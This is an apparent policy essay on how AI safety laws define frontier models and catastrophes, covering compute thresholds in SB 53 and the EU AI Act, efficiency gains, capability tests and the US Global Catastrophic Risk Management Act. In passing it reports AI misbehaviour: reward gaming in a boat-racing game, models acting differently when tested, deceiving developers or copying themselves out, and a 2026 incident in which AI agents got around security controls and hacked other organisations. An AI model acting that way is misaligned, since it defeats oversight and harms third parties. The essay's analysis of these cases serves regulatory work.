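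Engineers can estimate this amount in advance. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just under California's threshold, and training the same model on 34 trillion fragments would put it just over.

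SB 53 requires state officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on the amount of computing does well on the first two criteria. Because computing on that scale is expensive, the threshold also spares small companies, which the law's opening findings give as an aim.

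A legal rule that relies on a proxy can fail to serve its purpose if the proxy stops tracking what it stands for. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock call this "governance misspecification", adapting a term that AI safety researchers use when a system is given the wrong goal. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The system learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses while crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

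A rule that uses a numerical threshold as a proxy for risk can cover too much or too little. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit does both, because some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. Winter and Bullock still think it a better rule than "drive safely", since drivers and police can apply it without an argument. They accept rough proxies but object to ones that have stopped working.

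American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a numerical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, the government wanted to stop hostile countries from buying computers that could help design missiles and nuclear weapons. Officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. In 1991 the threshold was 195. Ordinary computers soon passed it, and controls on machines that foreign companies also sold were costing American firms business. The government raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 figure.

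Raising the threshold accounted for faster computers but not for new ways of combining them. By the late 1990s, buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. A limit on the speed of a single machine could not prevent this unless it was low enough to cover ordinary office computers. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

Winter and Bullock advise drafters to avoid proxies where possible. American antitrust law, for instance, simply bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Where a proxy is necessary, they want drafters to state its purpose in the text, so that officials and courts do not start treating the number as the goal. They also recommend regular reviews and a way to change the rule quickly. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

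The supercomputer export threshold measured a machine's speed in operations per second, while the thresholds in AI laws measure the total number of operations used in training. Linking small machines together, which was a way around the export rule, would not reduce that total. Developers can reduce it by finding better training methods, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so whether or not a law exists.

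### Two equally capable models

Suppose two companies, each with revenue of several billion dollars, train models that are equally good at everything, including helping someone make a nerve agent. The first company has efficient methods and uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations, while the second uses 2 × 10²⁶.

The EU's presumption applies to both models, since the first used eight times its threshold and the second used twenty times. California's law covers only the second model, as will New York's from January. Someone with bad intentions could do the same damage with either model, but the two state laws require only the second model's developer to publish a catastrophic risk assessment.

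The result could change if the 8 × 10²⁵ operations covered only the first stage of training. Developers now follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. California's count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If the first company used another 3 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would be covered. New York's amended definition follows California's closely and gives no obvious reason to expect a different count.

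The EU's count is wider, at least on paper, because a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the AI Act includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems might report 1.2 × 10²⁶ to the EU and 9 × 10²⁵ to California.

California's wording leaves a gap when one company further trains another's model. If the first company publishes its model for anyone to download, and a third company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Neither company meets that definition on the most natural reading, because the first used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the third used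 fewer, so nobody would have to report on the new model.

The drafters had a sensible reason for that wording. Without it, a student who spent an afternoon adjusting a very large downloaded model might have counted as a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines instead treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A third of 8 × 10²⁵ is about 2.7 × 10²⁵, so the third company would have duties in Europe.

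### Anthropic's training figures

The example of the efficient company is no longer hypothetical. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many had used considerably fewer. The models below 10²⁶ included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

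Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, so leaving it out would not be the explanation. backslashN (2026) reported this clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more.

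That qualification matters in law because most of SB 53's duties apply to particular models. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, so Anthropic probably still is one. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new *frontier model* and must report critical safety incidents involving its *frontier models*. For smaller models, the law only encourages incident reports. Anthropic could therefore have released several of the world's most capable models without any duty under SB 53 to publish a risk assessment for them. It has published safety reports on its models anyway, as it did before the law existed, but a company in the same position could lawfully publish less.

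The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify the number. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. People who followed the industry closely had assumed some models were over the threshold when they were under it. An official enforcing it would need the company's records.

Nothing in the figures suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Cheaper training is reason enough to do so, and the company supported SB 53. The threshold seems to have failed because of ordinary technical progress, as Winter and Bullock predicted for any rule of this kind. This makes it a better example of wording having its own effect than most cases in which a legislature lacked the will to act. The findings in SB 53 state an intention to cover "the very most advanced" systems. Industry lobbyists fought over many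 parts of the bill, but nobody's published demands included a law that missed frontier models because they had become efficient.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had warned of this in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which noted that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in 16 months and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in four years. Lawyers at Orrick had the opposite worry. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), they expected cheaper computing and heavy investment to push more and more developers over the threshold.

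In a few years, a company with old methods and plenty of chips could train a mediocre model using more than 10²⁶ operations, while a far more dangerous model stays under that threshold.

"Distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, can lower the computing needed still further. The computing that trained the better model does not count towards the new model's total. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) complains that other companies covertly use this method to approach frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost, then release the results without comparable safeguards, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint. New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the amended act dropped this provision when it adopted California's approach.

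### Lowering the line

The simplest response would be to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, as in Europe. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses that figure. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that 10²⁵ was about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

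According to figures Kaplan gave four days later, most of Anthropic's recent models are at least ten times below Sacks's estimate for the frontier. So 10²⁵ is much closer to the frontier than Sacks thought. His worry about smaller companies is still reasonable. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that, and the price is falling. A lower threshold would cover the models that are dangerous today, but it would also cover harmless ones in the future, and someone would have to keep adjusting it.

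### Designation, revenue, capability tests and revision

A regulator could instead decide model by model. The European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the 10²⁵ threshold, after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it should not count as posing systemic risk. This solves the problem of the two equally capable models, because the Commission can look at what they do.

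But designation requires officials who understand the models and are willing to annoy the companies that make them. It also comes too late to give developers the certainty California's drafters wanted, because a developer cannot know before training whether the Commission will designate its model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly analysis republished by California Compute (2025). Now only another act of the legislature can change the definition.

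Revenue is easy to check, and a company cannot reduce it by writing better software. It is a fair measure of which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it does not measure danger well. For example, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would fall below the $500 million threshold. The same amendments to SB 53 raised that threshold from $100 million.

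The revenue test does not catch models that the computing test misses, because a developer must meet both to have the heaviest duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue therefore has no duties under California's law for a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this, but it would also cover large companies that train only modest models.

A California bill from December 2026, SB 27, offers a better financial test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion in a year on frontier AI research and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. A spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product, and the $1 billion threshold would exempt Sacks's start-ups. The test could miss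 a company that cheaply copied somebody else's model.

Testing what a model can do comes closest to the purpose of these laws. Capability is already the formal test in the EU. A model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that they do. California requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds in their published plans, but those thresholds apply only to models that have already passed the law's computing threshold.

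Capability tests have practical problems. Officials can run them only once a model exists, and some dangers arise inside the company before release. A test may miss a capability because the tester prompted the model poorly, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Tests also go out of date as models improve. Because testing is expensive, regulators still need a cheap first filter to decide which of the many thousands of existing models to test.

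One possible filter is "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a threshold based on computing, one based on loss would treat two equally capable models alike even if one took more computing to train, at least if their abilities came from the first stage.

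Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company held to a limit on loss could do more reinforcement learning, so loss, like other proxies, would stop working once people had a reason to get around it.

California chose scheduled revision as its remedy, requiring its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. The department can still consider those figures, because the law requires it to assess recent developments. But its recommendations go to the legislature, where a new threshold would need a majority,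 and companies that had just escaped the old one could lobby against it.

An agency that can change its own rules moves faster. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to fall just under the limits and kept selling them there. A year later the department banned those too, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the new rule could take effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised to control any further redesign "the very next day". Still, the department took a year to close the first gap, which is a long time in the chip industry.

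A sensible law would probably use a computing threshold only to decide who has to register and answer questions, and set it low enough that efficiency gains would not make it obsolete for some years. A regulator could then use capability tests to decide who has the expensive duties. The EU's system comes closest to this. Whether it works better in practice depends on whether the Commission designates a model against the wishes of a powerful company.

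Mistakes in the threshold do less harm when the law imposes only light duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the California, New York and Illinois laws as a starting point because they mainly require transparency, and AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If the threshold in one of these laws misses a model, the public loses a report. The same mistake would matter much more under a law that required a licence or could block a release.

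### What a body count leaves out

A threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident excludes harm that builds up slowly. Suppose 20 hospitals use an AI system to decide which patients to see first, and it causes one avoidable death a month in each. After a year 240 people have died, but no incident has killed more than one. Property damage of $1 billion from a single cyberattack counts, but the same sum stolen from a million pensioners in separate frauds probably does not.

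Some outcomes that Bostrom counts as existential risks might involve no deaths or property damage. If AI helped a government set up a permanent dictatorship without bloodshed, the harm would probably not meet the threshold of 51 casualties. The EU's references to fundamental rights and society as a whole fit this case better, but they give companies much less guidance on what to measure.

The law is also hard to apply when a harm has many causes. An attacker might use one company's model to choose a pathogen, another's to solve problems in the laboratory and a third's to plan the release. Under SB 53, each developer must consider whether its own model would "materially contribute" to the deaths. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this test is easier for regulators to meet than New York's original one, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the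 developer did. But SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Each of the three companies could point out that its part of the answer was in a textbook, even if no textbook put the parts together.

Near misses are the most serious omission, because they are often the only warning before a catastrophe. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised other organisations' systems. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) called the incident's scale and sophistication shocking. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered hacking by OpenAI's systems, and that Scott Wiener, the state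 senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

The wording makes such a gap likely. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control or the theft of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. One clause covers near misses, requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That clause would not cover an agent that broke into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer. The EU's code is broader here, since signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

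Drafters had reasons to accept these omissions. Other laws already deal with medical negligence, fraud and discrimination, however imperfectly. A company can ask its staff whether a model might help to kill 50 people, but a phrase like "harm to society" could lead to years of litigation over its meaning. Reports of every near miss could overwhelm a small state office, although requiring a short form for only the worst ones would not.

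Politics mattered at least as much. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and tougher bill. He objected, among other things, that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a computing threshold, evidently because it asks much less of companies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

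Legislators also acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They chose a definition that covers a few companies immediately and left the rest to a later bill, which would need to pass before those other models became dangerous.

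## Turning words into duties: the US law on global catastrophic risk

A law that defines a catastrophe makes officials act only if it also gives somebody a duty. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 attempts this for catastrophic risk in general. It put the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" into American law, and directed the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks, plan for looking after Americans in a catastrophe, and rehearse the plan. RAND published an assessment for the department ten months after the deadline. There is no public sign of the plan or the rehearsal, but the Act's wording means that neither is overdue.

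### From Senate bill to defence act

Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the bill in June 2022. Their original text, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), put nearly every duty on the president, who had 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government. Representative Michael McCaul introduced a House version in July, but ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists nothing after that version's referral to a subcommittee the next day.

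The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved a revised version by voice vote in August. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), argued that the government should be better prepared for catastrophes, even though they are unlikely and hard to foresee. It mentioned AI as a technology that people might abuse with catastrophic results.

In October, Peters and Portman offered the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes and to which members attach many unrelated measures. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), no longer contained the president's committee. The change was easy to miss, and ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, relayed a Senate panel's statement that the defence bill would establish the committee. The House passed the final text by 350 votes to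 80 on 8 December and the Senate by 83 to 11 a week later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). President Biden signed it on 23 December. Few members are likely to have voted mainly on global catastrophic risk, since the same act authorised $847 billion for national defence.

The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022) notes that the negotiators left out House provisions requiring federal agencies to monitor diseases that pass from animals to people and help prevent their spread. The Act requires a report on pandemics, among other dangers, but not this monitoring and prevention work.

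### The missing words about extinction

The enacted definitions, in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, differ from the June bill's as follows.

| Term | Bill of June 2022 | Enacted text | When the wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | By August, in committee |
| Global catastrophic risk | The risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation worldwide | The risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back" civilisation worldwide | Between 11 October and 8 December |
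| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, "or lead to human extinction" | Threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" | Between 11 October and 8 December |

The official record does not explain why the extinction clause was removed. The Senate committee wrote in its report that the August revision "clarified defined terms", but that revision kept the clause, as did the October amendment. The statement accompanying the final text covers most of the homeland security provisions in a single entry, which says only that the agreement includes the House's version "with modifying amendments". In its report, printed five days after the House vote, the Senate committee still warned that such threats could lead to human extinction. Someone may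 have thought the phrase alarming or redundant, but no document supports either explanation.

The deletion barely changed which dangers the Act covers. Anything that killed everybody would also do "significant harm to human civilization", so the new definition still covers it. The secretary must still report expert estimates of existential risk over the next 30 years, and that term still refers to human extinction.

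The words that replaced the clause made a larger difference. The June bill required a threat to civilisation "at the global scale", while the enacted definition also covers the failure of critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems vital to the United States. A cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for months could therefore count as a global catastrophic threat even if other countries were unaffected. An official could devote much of a report to national dangers like this, but the separate duty to estimate existential risk makes it hard to leave out extinction entirely.

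Another definition, that of "catastrophic incident", does more to limit the Act, and it never mentioned extinction. The duty to plan for people's basic needs applies to such incidents, which include any disaster causing extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", such as a very large earthquake in California. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" govern the assessment but not the planning duty.

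### Shall, will and should

The reporting clause creates a duty that Congress can check. The secretary "shall submit" a detailed assessment to four named committees of Congress within a year of 23 December 2022, and every ten years after that. If no report arrives by the end of December 2023, the committees know which official is responsible.

The secretary of homeland security has less power under the Act than the original bill gave the president. The president can order the Pentagon and the State Department to contribute, but the secretary has to ask. The October amendment told the secretary to "conduct" an assessment, while the Act tells the secretary and FEMA's administrator to "coordinate" one with senior people from sixteen listed parts of the government. The Federal Reserve was on the October list but not the final one. A closing clause in the U.S. Code limits the secretary's new authority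 to coordinating and assisting with the assessments and reports, so the secretary could not use the Act to compel the energy department to help with the basic-needs plan.

The Act also changed "will" to "should". The June bill required the strategy for meeting basic needs to describe the actions "the President will take", while the Act requires it to describe actions "the Federal Government should take". Reporters and opponents could quote the bill's commitment back at a president, but a list of good ideas that no particular person has agreed to carry out could satisfy the Act's wording.

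The secretary "shall" give Congress recommendations on readiness and "may" include them in a later report. This option is sensible because it saves producing two documents, but the recommendations have no deadline of their own, and the later report might never fall due.

### Deadlines that never start

The plan for basic needs is an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which describes how federal agencies work together in emergencies. The annex must cover food, water, shelter, communications, health and sanitation, and public safety. It must also assume that state and local governments barely function, several kinds of infrastructure have failed, and the armed forces are too busy to help much. The annex would be hard to write, and the Act sets no deadline for it.

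FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex being added, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline starts to run until the annex is added.

The June bill set deadlines throughout. If Congress had enacted it on the same day, the president would have owed a strategy by 23 December 2023 and an implementation plan 90 days after issuing it. The exercise would have followed within a year and the final report within another, so the president would have had to finish by 22 March 2026 at the latest. The U.S. Senate committee's August revision replaced the dated strategy with the undated annex, which made that duty much easier to postpone. The revision also added the requirement to repeat the assessment every ten years.

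The June bill also required the president to make the strategy public, apart from any restricted annex, and to submit the assessment in unclassified form. The final law included neither requirement. FEMA could therefore have written an annex without publishing it, so the absence of a published one does not prove that the work was never done.

### A duty without a budget

The global catastrophic risk provisions contain no authorisation of appropriations. Congress uses this kind of clause to approve spending, often up to a limit, before a separate appropriation provides the money. A few lines earlier, the same chapter of the Code includes one for running FEMA. It set the limit for 2008 at 10 per cent more than Congress had appropriated for 2007 and raised it by another 10 per cent in each of the next two years, so the 2010 limit was a third higher than the 2007 appropriation.

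That clause covered nothing after 2010, but Congress has continued to fund FEMA. The secretary could therefore pay for catastrophic risk work from the department's general budget. But the work then competes with hurricane response, border security and the department's many other duties, and an official defending it cannot point to a sum that Congress intended for it.

Peters and Portman's October package authorised appropriations for a separate programme to train communities for technological hazards, but not for the catastrophic risk provisions. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, marked the Senate bill's discretionary cost "not estimated". The committee therefore recommended a national plan for feeding and sheltering people after a civilisation-threatening disaster without a public estimate of what even the planning would cost. The lack of authorised funding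 and a cost estimate probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also left FEMA with fewer resources afterwards.

### If an agency does nothing

The Act sets no penalty for missing a deadline. A court can sometimes order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but the person suing must show that the agency's failure harmed them personally, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that about a late report on asteroids. American courts have generally left Congress to resolve disputes over reports that agencies must send it.

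Members of Congress can press a department to act by writing letters, calling the secretary to a hearing or withholding money. The same defence act shows how withholding money works. One provision limited certain Pentagon funds until the department produced a shared vocabulary for "information operations", such as influence campaigns. Another, in the Senate's version, withheld a quarter of the operating money for the defence secretary's office until 15 days after the department delivered an overdue strategy on the same subject. The final act kept both, with clarifications to the second. Congress had first asked for this work in an act for 2020 and seems to have lost patience after about three years.

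For the basic-needs plan, a similar clause might read: "By 1 June 2027, the Administrator shall publish the annex and send it to the four committees. Until then, the agency may spend no more than 75 per cent of its headquarters travel budget." This gives a single official a deadline and makes delay inconvenient for people with influence over the work. Members would have to care enough about catastrophic risk to put political effort into the clause, and the original sponsors could no longer pursue it together in the Senate, because Portman left in January 2023.

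### What officials have done

| Duty | Responsible official | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate an assessment | Secretary and FEMA administrator | None of its own | RAND assessed six hazards for the department |
| Report to four committees | Secretary | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND's assessment appeared in October 2024; the next report is due in 2033 |
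| Add the basic-needs annex | Secretary | None | No public sign of it |
| Lead an exercise | FEMA administrator | One year after the annex | Not due unless the annex exists |
| Recommend action to Congress | Secretary | None | No public sign of it |
| Report on the strategy and exercise | Secretary | One year after the exercise | Not due unless the exercise has happened |

RAND closely followed the Act's wording in choosing what to study. The Act's definition of threats gives as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and dangers from emerging technologies. RAND assessed the first five and chose AI as its emerging technology. The Act does not name AI, but its reference to emerging technologies was broad enough to include it.

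The Act sets no minimum death toll for a global catastrophe. RAND considered deaths as well as damage to ecosystems, societal stability and people's capabilities, which is a reasonable way to interpret harm to "civilization". It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI accounted for the increase, while the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes was not growing. RAND treated AI partly as something that could worsen the other dangers, and stressed how uncertain the estimates were.

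The examples in the definition seem to have shaped the research more than the instruction to prepare "a comprehensive list" of threats, however unlikely, did. The research covered six hazards, which is manageable but a short list. The ten-year interval between required reports makes this worse. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria within two months of RAND's publication, but the Act does not require another report until December 2033, though the secretary could commission one sooner. The October amendment had asked how the risk might change over the next 30 years. The Act shortened that forecast to ten, so the first forecast will have almost run out by 2033.

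FEMA lost at least 2,000 employees in 2025, and in May of that year its acting head withdrew its strategic plan for 2022 to 2026. Withdrawing the plan did not cancel any duty under the Act. *Report required*, an unofficial copy of the reporting clause, showed the reporting duty still in force in April 2026, and *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* showed the planning duty still in force in September. The staff losses probably matter more, because writing the annex takes people who understand emergency planning. The Trump administration also largely dismantled the US Agency for International Development, whose administrator is one of the people the secretary must work with.

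These changes cannot explain the whole delay. The Biden administration had two years after the signing to add the annex, with a larger FEMA and its strategic plan intact, but did not publish one.

### What the vocabulary changed

The Act has one clear result, the RAND assessment. The department might have commissioned something like it anyway, but the assessment covers six hazards taken from the statute's examples, which suggests that the department was responding to the law. Federal officials who want to raise extinction in a meeting can also now cite a definition in the US Code, which should make the subject sound less eccentric, though it is unknown how often anyone has done so.

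Other legislators have shown little interest in the definitions. California and New York wrote their own for their AI laws, although a federal definition already existed. That definition would have been of little use to a company trying to work out whether a law covered a particular model.

Comparing the two main duties is more informative. The same Act gave both to the same officials, under the same definitions. For the assessment, which had a date and named recipients, they produced something recognisable, though late. They have no public result for the annex, which had no date. This is only mild evidence that deadlines work, because the tasks differ so much. The department could hand the assessment to a contractor, while the annex needs agencies to agree on who would feed the country if much of the government had stopped working.

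A deadline would not have guaranteed the annex, as the White House's late DNA screening policy shows. But under the June bill, critics could by now point to a series of missed dates, whereas the enacted text lets FEMA correctly say that it is not overdue.

This fits the rival explanation, that wording reflects how much anyone wanted to act, at least as well as the view that wording matters by itself. Congress accepted the vocabulary of catastrophic risk but declined to add a standing committee, a budget or a date for the plan. As with the congressional aide who redirected money to ethics research, a small group of well-placed people could change the text when few others cared about the subject, but this time they secured no funding. The Act also does not require any official to make a catastrophe less likely. Its practical duties concern studying the danger and looking after survivors, so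 FEMA could comply with every clause without reducing the chance of an engineered pandemic.

### The Welsh alternative

Wales has tried to make long-term thinking a routine duty. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, including ministers and local councils, to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must consider long-term needs and how to prevent problems. The act does not mention human extinction, but its duties apply to ordinary decisions every year rather than to one report a decade.

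It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and can review their performance. A body that receives recommendations from a review must publish its response and explain any decision not to follow them. The auditor general examines whether bodies have set and pursued their objectives properly.

The best-known case is a proposed relief road for the M4 motorway. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against it under the act, and the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. A government short of money might have cancelled it without any law about future generations. The act probably helped opponents make their case, but nobody can say how much.

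The act's broad duties are weak in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, treating the duty as general and aspirational. Its influence therefore depends less on judges than on the commissioner, who has staff, a budget and a reason to keep reading the reports. The American act created no equivalent. The closest thing in the June bill was the president's committee, which Peters and Portman had dropped by October.

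## Applying old laws to new technologies, and where courts stop it

Even the undemanding Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act got through Congress only as part of a defence bill. An official who wants to act sooner can argue that a new danger falls under a broad term in an old statute, such as "national defense" or "air pollutant". Her agency then issues a rule or an order on that basis, and its lawyers defend the reading if anybody sues. The agency can act within a few months, but a lawsuit can take years, and American courts have become much less willing to accept such readings.

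The members of the Biological Weapons Convention did something similar when they agreed that it covers artificially created agents, but they were interpreting their own text. An American agency interprets a law that Congress wrote, and a judge can overrule its interpretation.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 AI order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the government put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The act's powers depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has widened several times. The definition now covers military and energy production, aid to foreign militaries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". This broad definition made it easy for officials to use a law written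 with tanks and steel in mind to speed up the production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping novices make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Until the department wrote a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models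 from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models behave dangerously.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey from the Institute for Law and AI, traces this demand mainly to section 705 of the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. The argument was that the government may collect information about a model that could help someone make a bioweapon or attack the power grid, because such a model affects homeland security and critical infrastructure, both of which are part of national defence. Federal reporting on loss of control of AI thus became compulsory without a vote in Congress.

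Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups objected that the act was about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. The survey calls both arguments legally dubious. The order asked for information and did not directly restrict anything, and section 705 does not require a declared emergency.

Critics had a better argument in the history of section 705. Commerce had used it mostly for one-time surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Biden's order required reports "on an ongoing basis", in peacetime. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of their owners and workers. His remark had no legal force, but it shows that Biden's use of the section was unusual.

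No court ruled on the question. Commerce began requiring reports by late January 2024, three months after the order, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The new president did not want to use the definition of "national defense" for this purpose, although the definition had not changed.

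The act contains stronger powers than section 705. One provision lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The survey suggests that a government could in theory use it to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety requirements, which would amount to a partial licensing system. It describes this as unlikely, because presidents have been reluctant to use the provision even in serious emergencies.

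Another provision, section 708, can be applied to AI with a less creative reading. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. AI companies could use it to share safety standards or agree on how fast to scale up training. It might help them adopt common limits like those OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, since competitors who agree to hold back a product otherwise risk a lawsuit.

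### Other statutes that officials could stretch

The survey examined whether existing laws would let the US government track and license advanced AI models and the chips used to train them. It found that, in short, they would not, but it still reviewed the possibilities and deliberately included some far-fetched ones.

| Law | Broad words | Possible use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | "item" and "export", which can include software and data | Licences for sending dangerous models abroad | Published software is generally exempt, and restricting publication may violate free speech |
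| Procurement Act | An "economical and efficient" system of buying | Safety conditions in federal contracts | A company can do without federal money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Lawsuits against developers who release models carelessly | The commission protects consumers and has little experience with weapons |
| Atomic Energy Act | "Restricted Data" about nuclear weapons | Permits for models that could work out weapon designs | Free speech, and the difficulty of proving that a developer expected harm |
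| Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act | "knowingly" assisting weapons development | Lawsuits to stop the release of a model that would help terrorists | No precedent, and releasing a model may not count as knowing assistance |
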